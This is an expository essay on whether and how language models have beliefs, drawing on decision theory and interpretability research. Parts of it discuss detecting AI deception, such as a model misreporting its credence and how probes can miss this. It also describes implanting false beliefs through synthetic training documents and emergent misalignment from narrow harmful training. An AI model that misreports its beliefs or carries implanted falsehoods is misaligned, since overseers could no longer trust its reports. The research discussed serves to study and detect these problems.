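According to interpretationism, having beliefs consists in being open to this kind of successful prediction. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Daniel Dennett's view that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Smolin and Wilder cite a similar formulation by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if its actions are predictable enough on the hypothesis that it is rational and has them.

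A well-known difficulty is that this view may count too many things as believers. We can predict a thermometer's reading by supposing that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to report the truth. Dennett's answer is that attributing beliefs to a system must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The thermometer doesn't meet this condition, because describing it as a column of expanding liquid is enough to explain its reading.

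A rival description might be that a language model works like a simple program, which adds up a patient's risk factors and recommends screening above a fixed score. That could explain why many of the model's answers agree, but not why the strongest models adjust their decisions to new odds, so the transfer tests favour the belief description. Because z and the answers both depend on the patient's details, it would be useful to know how much z improves predictions made directly from those details.

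Many philosophers would want more than successful prediction before attributing beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Eric Schwitzgebel's 2011 judgement that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept representationalism, the view that beliefs depend on what is inside the believer's head. Even on an interpretationist view, different combinations of beliefs and desires can predict the same choices, a problem decision theorists have studied for decades.

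### From choices to probabilities

If someone values each extra pound equally and is indifferent between £20 and a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, they act as if the probability of rain is 0.2. But people may not value each pound equally, so we need to know their desires before we can infer their beliefs from their choices. Frank Ramsey found a solution in the 1920s. He began with an event for which a person doesn't mind whether they get the better prize if it happens or if it doesn't, which means they treat it as having an even chance. Gambles on that event reveal how much the person values different outcomes, and Ramsey could then use those values to measure their other beliefs.

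Leonard Savage proved a related theorem in 1954. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one set of probabilities, together with a suitable set of utilities, represents the person as maximising expected utility. Utility measures how much the person values an outcome, and expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes using such results to measure degrees of belief from using them to justify the claim that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability.

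Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that these representation theorems don't show that the probabilities and utilities describe anyone's actual state of mind. We can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank clerk even though it isn't one.

Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem uses only his preferences, so it assigns him the beliefs he had before the blow. An interpretationist could reply that this state is impossible, because beliefs and desires are whatever makes sense of someone's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this assumption isn't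 part of the theorem and needs its own defence.

They think evidence from psychology counts against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer, which is hard to reconcile with maximising expected utility. Smolin and Wilder's equation assumes less, since it allows choices to vary at random around a threshold, but it still assumes a stable relation between beliefs and choices.

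### The same choices with different beliefs

The probabilities in these theorems are unique only if we assume that the person has probabilities and maximises expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the same preferences are compatible with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. His example replaces each probability p with

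B = 9p + 1

and replaces expected utility with the sum of B·u − u over the possible outcomes, where u is an outcome's utility. Take the bet that gains 9 points if a patient has kidney disease and loses 1 otherwise, and suppose each point has a utility of 1. Declining is worth zero on either rule. Accepting is worth:

| Probability of disease | Expected utility | B for disease | B for no disease | Value by the new rule |
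|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | 1.45 | 9.55 | −4.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 9 |

At 20%, for example, the new rule gives (2.8 × 9 − 9) + (8.2 × −1 + 1) = 16.2 − 7.2 = 9. Its value is always nine times the expected utility, so both rules recommend the same choices. But B isn't a probability, because an impossible event gets 1 instead of 0, and the values for disease and no disease add up to 11 instead of the 10 that a certainty gets. Meacham and Weisberg give another substitute, 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.2 into −0.75 and 0.9 into 8. With a suitable decision rule, it also preserves every choice.

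*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends the view that p and B in Zynda's example describe the same beliefs in different units. It compares them with measurements of length. We could record one metre as 10, two metres as 100 and three metres as 1,000, and then multiply the numbers when we lay rods end to end. This would change how we write the laws of physics without changing the rods. Similarly, we can recover p from B as (B − 1)/9, and the new decision rule compensates for the change of scale.

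Zynda drew a more drastic conclusion, that only the order of someone's beliefs is real. On this view it makes sense to say that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that they think it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, partly because how much more likely someone thinks one thing is than another helps to explain their behaviour. People need little thought to choose between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on an absurd claim, but they may hesitate between two absurd claims.

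Other alternatives can't be dismissed as a change of units. Suppose a second person thinks the disease has a 50% chance, but cares less about gains when the patient is ill and more about losses when the patient is well. For this person, the 9 points are worth only 3.6, and losing 1 point feels like losing 1.6. The bet's value is then

0.5 × 3.6 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 1

which is the same as 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1. If the person adjusts all gains and losses in this way, every bet on the disease will have the same value for both people. A third person might have a 45% degree of belief but be cautious about risk, squaring the belief in the better outcome before using it as a weight. Since 0.45² is about 0.2, this also leads to the same choice. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats such cases as different psychologies that produce the same preferences.

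Smolin and Wilder's equation has the same ambiguity. If we multiply the odds for every case and for the threshold by four, a z of 20% becomes 50%, a threshold of 10% becomes 31%, and the predicted decisions stay the same. The numerical probability answers rule out this rescaling only because the equation assumes that they equal z on average. As with the prior and the criterion in the persona experiments, more decisions of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity.

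### Simplicity and naturalness

One reply is that we should prefer the simplest interpretation, as scientists do elsewhere. In the 50% account, the model must discount the stated payoffs by exactly enough to cancel its higher belief, and must also report 20% when it believes 50%. In the ordinary account, the model uses the payoffs as stated and reports what it believes. The transfer results strengthen this argument, because the same distortions would have to occur in medicine, Werewolf and social science.

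David Lewis argued that we should also favour natural properties when we interpret what someone believes. We should say they believe grass is green rather than "green until 2030 and blue afterwards", even if both fit everything they have done so far. By analogy, we might prefer probabilities to Zynda's numbers because probabilities start at zero and add up. This is a reasonable basis for choosing between them, but where two descriptions represent the same beliefs, they differ only in notation.

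When the accounts represent different beliefs, simplicity is a good guide only if the system is likely to be simple, and a language model might not be. Training that rewards good decisions could leave it with an inflated estimate of a risk and too much reluctance to act on it, because the two errors would cancel in its decisions. The 20% account is the better starting hypothesis because it is simpler, but the behaviour doesn't prove it.

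An interpretationist can accept that sometimes there is no fact about which of several belief attributions is right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. We can't always tell whether they believe it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and there may be no deeper truth. That indeterminacy is harmless for the keycard, but it matters more if a model reports a 20% chance of disease and we can't tell whether it believes 20% or 50%, because the report is honest in the first case and misleading in the second.

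### When the goals are unknown too

According to Smith and colleagues, knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us to infer the third. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know it wants to eat or escape. Researchers disagree about what goals, if any, language models have, so they often have to infer beliefs and goals together from behaviour that fits many combinations of the two.

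One example from Smith and colleagues is a multiple-choice question about viruses. The user says that the correct answer will help in making a biological weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. A wrong letter could be a mistake made while trying to help, a deliberate attempt to mislead the user, or an attempt to refuse within the required format. When they gave this prompt to Gemma 3 27B, it often added a note admitting that its answer was meant to disrupt the user's plan. The note makes an attempt to deceive less likely, but the letter alone would have fitted all three explanations.

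Researchers can't always separate these explanations by changing the prompt, because a new prompt may change a model's beliefs as well as its incentives. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept to this identity when questioned. They think the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. But when a prompt cast it as an implausible character, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again once asked to stop roleplaying. A model's false statement about its identity might therefore be an honest mistake, a lie or part of a fiction.

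Smolin and Wilder reduce the problem by specifying the payoffs and asking questions that give a model little obvious reason to mislead anyone. This makes the beliefs they infer more reliable, but it leaves out the situations that matter most for detecting deception. If a model thought a disease was 50% likely but consistently answered and acted as if it were 20% likely, their method would assign it a z of 20%, the same as for a model that sincerely believed 20%.

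Smith and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be easier to interpret because their actions can contradict what they say. In a conversation, a model's statements are also its actions, so when two statements conflict, it is not obvious which one expresses the model's belief. Agents would provide more evidence, though researchers would still have to work out the agents' goals.

### Predictive and representational belief

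Smolin and Wilder have good evidence that the strongest models they tested have degrees of belief, in the predictive sense, about these cases. Attributing these beliefs to the models predicts new kinds of decision, and the equation would have failed if the answers had been unrelated or had moved in opposite directions. For weaker models, it is safer to rank the cases by how likely they seem to the model than to assign each a precise probability. The result covers only single decisions about true-or-false unknowns.

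A model's belief about a single case can change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the passages. Decisions and probability reports also predicted each other better when they followed the same passage. The belief that predicts decisions therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the text it has just written.

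The evidence for belief in the representational sense is much weaker. Smolin and Wilder's prompts told the models to give their reasoning before each answer. A capable model could estimate the probability afresh each time, write it down and compare it with the threshold. Its sixteen answers would then agree because it had reasoned similarly about the same case, without consulting any lasting internal state. Each written estimate would guide only one answer, so it would not count as a belief shared by all of them.

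*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* restates the four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) for an internal state to count as a belief. Such states should generally be true, cohere with one another, occur across domains and help produce the system's output. Smolin and Wilder found coherence and consistency across domains in the answers, but they did not identify an internal state with these properties. That state need not be a stored number such as 0.2. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (2021) argues that a theory treating beliefs as internal representations can explain degrees of belief through dispositions to form those representations.

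Researchers could search inside a model for a quantity that rises and falls with the inferred z from case to case, and then alter it. If z corresponds to a single internal belief, the probability reports, screening decisions and bets should all shift in the same direction. If only the reports changed, z would be a summary of several processes that normally give consistent results.

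## Networks that behave alike and compute differently

Repeated runs helped narrow down why AI agents fail at long tasks, because the rival explanations predicted different results. When rival mechanisms would produce the same results, researchers have to look inside the system. They can read and change every number in an artificial network, but the measurements may still fit several explanations.

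### Two networks with the same output

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks that show the problem exactly. Each has four units that are either on or off. In the recurrent network, every unit reads the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule correctly 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the unit. The other network is a feed-forward chain, in which the first unit switches on or off at random and each later unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time.

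An experimenter sets unit 1, waits for two updates and reads the output, which is unit 1 in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain. The chain's output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.697² + 0.303², or 57.8%. In the recurrent network, unit 1 affects the other three units at the first update, and they affect it at the second. Each of the other starting values affects two of those three units, so its effects cancel. The output again matches the input 57.8% of the time, so the experimenter cannot distinguish the networks with any number of these trials.

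Recording one interior unit can distinguish the two networks. After one update, unit 2 depends on units 1, 3 and 4 in the recurrent network, but only on unit 1 in the chain. Even if the sensor is wrong on 10% of trials, about 17 recordings of unit 2 would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network when it is the true one. Recording all four units would reduce the number of trials needed to about four.

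Whether the two networks behave alike also depends on the delay. After four updates, the recurrent network's output would match the input 51.2% of the time, while the chain's would match it 50% of the time because its first unit has since changed at random. We could therefore tell these two networks apart by their behaviour, though we would need roughly 10,000 trials. But He and colleagues proved that for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, some feed-forward network behaves identically.

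### The cost of establishing a claim

Their general rule is that an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if its data would separate the true mechanism from every mechanism that would make the claim false. The cost is

average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α)/D*

Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim. D* is the average evidence per trial against the mechanism that is hardest to rule out among those that would make the claim false, when the experimenter uses the most informative mix of the available experiments. If D* is zero, no amount of data from those experiments is enough to establish the claim.

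In the example, each recording of unit 2 adds about 0.17 to the evidence against the chain. With α at 0.05, ln(1/α) is 3.0, and 3.0/0.17 gives the 17 trials. But the chain is only one alternative. To show that the network is recurrent in the relevant sense, the experimenter would have to rule out every network that is not, which may take more trials.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues then looked for circuits, small sets of components that carry the information a network needs for a task. They gave a network two inputs that called for different answers and copied the activations of a few components from the second run into the first. If this changed the first run's answer to the second's more than 90% of the time, they counted those components as sufficient. The table gives the size of the smallest sufficient set. In the language models, the components are attention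 heads.

| Networks and task | Accuracy | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| 30 recurrent networks, telling whether a count is odd or even | 100% | 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small, choosing the right name | about 99% | 3 heads |
| Five GPT-2 models with different random seeds, same task | about 99% | 2 heads in each |
| Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, naming capital cities | at least 99.9% | 3, 2 and 3 heads |

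The five GPT-2 models shared a design and training recipe and differed only in the random seed, which determines chance features of training such as the initial weights. All five needed two heads at the 90% threshold, but some needed three at 95%. In one model, the number needed at 95% rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%.

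These differences in circuit size are real but easy to overinterpret. A pair of heads that succeeds 94% of the time counts as sufficient at one threshold but not at the other. A network that stores a count in three units may also follow the same steps as one that stores it in two, so circuit size shows how widely a network spreads the information but not which algorithm it uses.

In seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they tested 223 claims that some set of heads, no larger than a given size, was sufficient, and certified 220 of them. They had chosen claims that pilot experiments suggested were true, so the high success rate is weak evidence about circuit claims in general. More impressively, they had predicted the resources each test would need, and 89% of the tests fell within the predicted range.

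The number of trials needed depends mainly on how close a circuit's success rate is to the threshold. By the formula above, showing that one set of heads exceeds 90% takes at least 290 trials if its true success rate is 94%, but at least 5,200 if it is 91%. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimating the success rate from only 100 prompts still led to accepting it 38% of the time. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient is harder still. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

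### Many explanations of one network

A single network can also have many explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A".

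They tried two strategies that researchers also use on larger networks. In the first, they deleted parts of the network and kept every remaining circuit that still gave all the right answers. They found 85 such circuits, and the neurons in each could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. In the second, they started with two algorithms and searched for neurons that, when altered, changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

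A network can have many interpretations partly because a neuron's activation is a number, while a logic gate has only two values. If a neuron adds two binary inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as true, and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not remove the ambiguity.

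The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because they count circuits that differ by one connection separately. A circuit that works alone also may not be the one the intact network uses. The problem is less severe in some networks. In each of the five GPT-2 models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient at the 90% threshold. This identifies the smallest circuit but doesn't show what its heads compute.

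Méloux and colleagues think the importance of uniqueness depends on the purpose of the explanation. Several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. If the aim is to understand what the network actually does, they recommend stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, and they leave open whether a unique explanation is always achievable. For a claim about belief, uniqueness matters at least when someone wants to monitor or edit the belief, because where they should look depends on which neurons the explanation places it in.

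Networks with the same wiring can also compute differently. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied 50 models of fruit-fly vision that all used the fly's measured wiring but had different trained strengths. A search for a small set of cell types that could preserve the tuning of the motion-detecting cells succeeded in only 25 models. Silencing the motion-detecting cells severely impaired motion perception in 40 of the 50. A finding from one trained model may therefore not hold for others with the same wiring.

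### What an intervention establishes

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several claims that researchers often conflate. If a simple classifier, called a probe, can read information from a network's activations, the information is present, but the network may not use it. If changing a component changes the network's behaviour, the component is causally relevant, but its role may still be unclear. Even when researchers know what several components do, they still have to find out how those components depend on one another.

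When researchers temporarily silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing apparently disrupts other regions that can manage without this one once they have adjusted, so a large effect may exaggerate a component's importance. A small effect may also hide a component's importance, because in language models, later components can partly compensate as soon as researchers remove an attention head.

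Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform and predicting which other quantities should change, and which should not, when researchers alter that component. By this standard, using a vector to steer a model towards a persona shows that the vector affects the model's behaviour, but not that it represents a prior probability.

### How models keep track of someone else's belief

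Steele, Wen and Han (2026) came close to meeting this standard in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. To find where language models separate belief from reality, they gave the models statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then asked either what colour Anna thinks the cup is or what colour it actually is.

They first looked for a small part of the activations that held the colour. When they copied this part from an example with a different colour, the answer changed to that colour. The part they found using questions about Anna's belief also worked on questions about reality. Across models from three families, it had 87% to 95% of the effect it had on questions about her belief. This part therefore holds a colour but doesn't determine whether the colour belongs to Anna's belief or to reality.

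The model selects between the believed colour and the real one at the end of the question. To test how, researchers can copy part of the activations at that point from another text, in which someone believes that a different object is green, into a question about the real colour of Anna's cup. If that part carried a colour, the model would answer "green". If it carried an instruction to report the belief, the model would answer "blue", the believed colour of the cup. In the experiments, the answer always switched to the believed colour from the text being asked about and never to the one from the copied text. Copying a separate part of the activations switched the answer to the real colour in the same way, and neither part could produce much of the other's effect.

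A swap can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed the selecting part during ordinary processing. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the part for belief reduced accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero, and removing the part for reality reduced accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The swap and removal experiments test different predictions, so together they support the claim that these parts affect the model's answers and have a specific role in producing them.

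In one Qwen model in the study, a probe on the colour word could tell perfectly whether the word came from the statement about belief or the one about reality. Yet the part of the activations that controlled the colour at that word did not control whether the model reported the belief or the reality. Someone who relied on the probe alone would have looked in the wrong place for where the model chooses between them.

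The results come from short, formulaic texts and models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. More importantly, they concern how a model represents another person's belief, not whether the model has beliefs of its own. "Reality" in the experiment is only what the text states, so a model's output can describe a red cup without the model believing that there is a cup. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the internal states they found meet philosophers' criteria for belief.

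### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can study a model's beliefs by trying to create a new one and checking whether it behaves like the rest of the model's knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents for each false fact. One such fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the fact when debating another model. They also used probes to check whether the model's activations represented the fact as true.

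The trained models usually passed all three tests, unless the false fact contradicted basic knowledge. Models that had only read the fact in their prompt also used it in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. Standard probes classified the fact as true in both groups, so a positive probe result does not show that a belief will last.

A harder test used a smaller model and a probe trained specifically to separate false implanted facts from true statements. The probe caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe can detect a difference even if the model believes the implanted facts. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text, and the probe may have detected traces of those words.

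These probes only read internal states. Researchers could test whether one such state guides all the answers by swapping it, as in the cup experiments, and checking whether the recipe, the oven code and the estimate of a bakery's running costs change together.

Implanting a fact can also change a model's unrelated beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Qwen3-14B on documents about invented AI behaviours and then asked it whether unrelated things were real. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. When they instead trained an earlier version of the model and added the resulting change in weights to the finished one, the figure was only 25%, and the model still accepted the invented companies and other entities in the documents as real. Tests of implanted facts therefore need unrelated falsehoods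 as a control, because a model that accepts the implanted falsehood may have become more likely to accept falsehoods in general.

Playing a character has a much shallower effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures who held beliefs we now know to be false. They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly much more widely. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the shift measured on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

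| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is an imperfect comparison because it uses different false statements, and its shift comes from the ones about historical atrocities. But the first row is striking because those models identified themselves as the historical figure 98% of the time. Putting biographical facts in the prompt, the method that had led a model to identify itself as Hitler, also changed what models said but barely changed what the probes classified as true. A sigmoid that describes how readily a model adopts a persona therefore need not describe a change in what the model represents as true.

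Behaviour and probes can each mislead, as the second row suggests. Intensive character training made the model defend its claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but shifted the probe's ratings less than half as much. The two kinds of evidence still partly agree, because the models were more likely to defend individual statements that the probe rated closer to true.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe facts in its prompt as deeply as facts it was trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a special field before each document that stated the fact, and then put new facts in that field. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on a new fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time on simple questions, up from 9% before training. It gave up the facts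 more readily under pressure than models trained on a single fact did. The researchers also used a method that estimates which words an internal state makes more likely, including words the model doesn't write. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but not when the trained model did.

They then rewarded the model for acting on the stated fact without mentioning where it came from. Its scores rose on several tests, in some cases to the level of models trained on a single fact. But the reward was almost the same as their main measure of belief, so the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. The internal readings are better evidence because the training did not reward them directly. Even so, the absence of words like "false" could mean the model had stopped checking the fact, not that it represented the fact as true.
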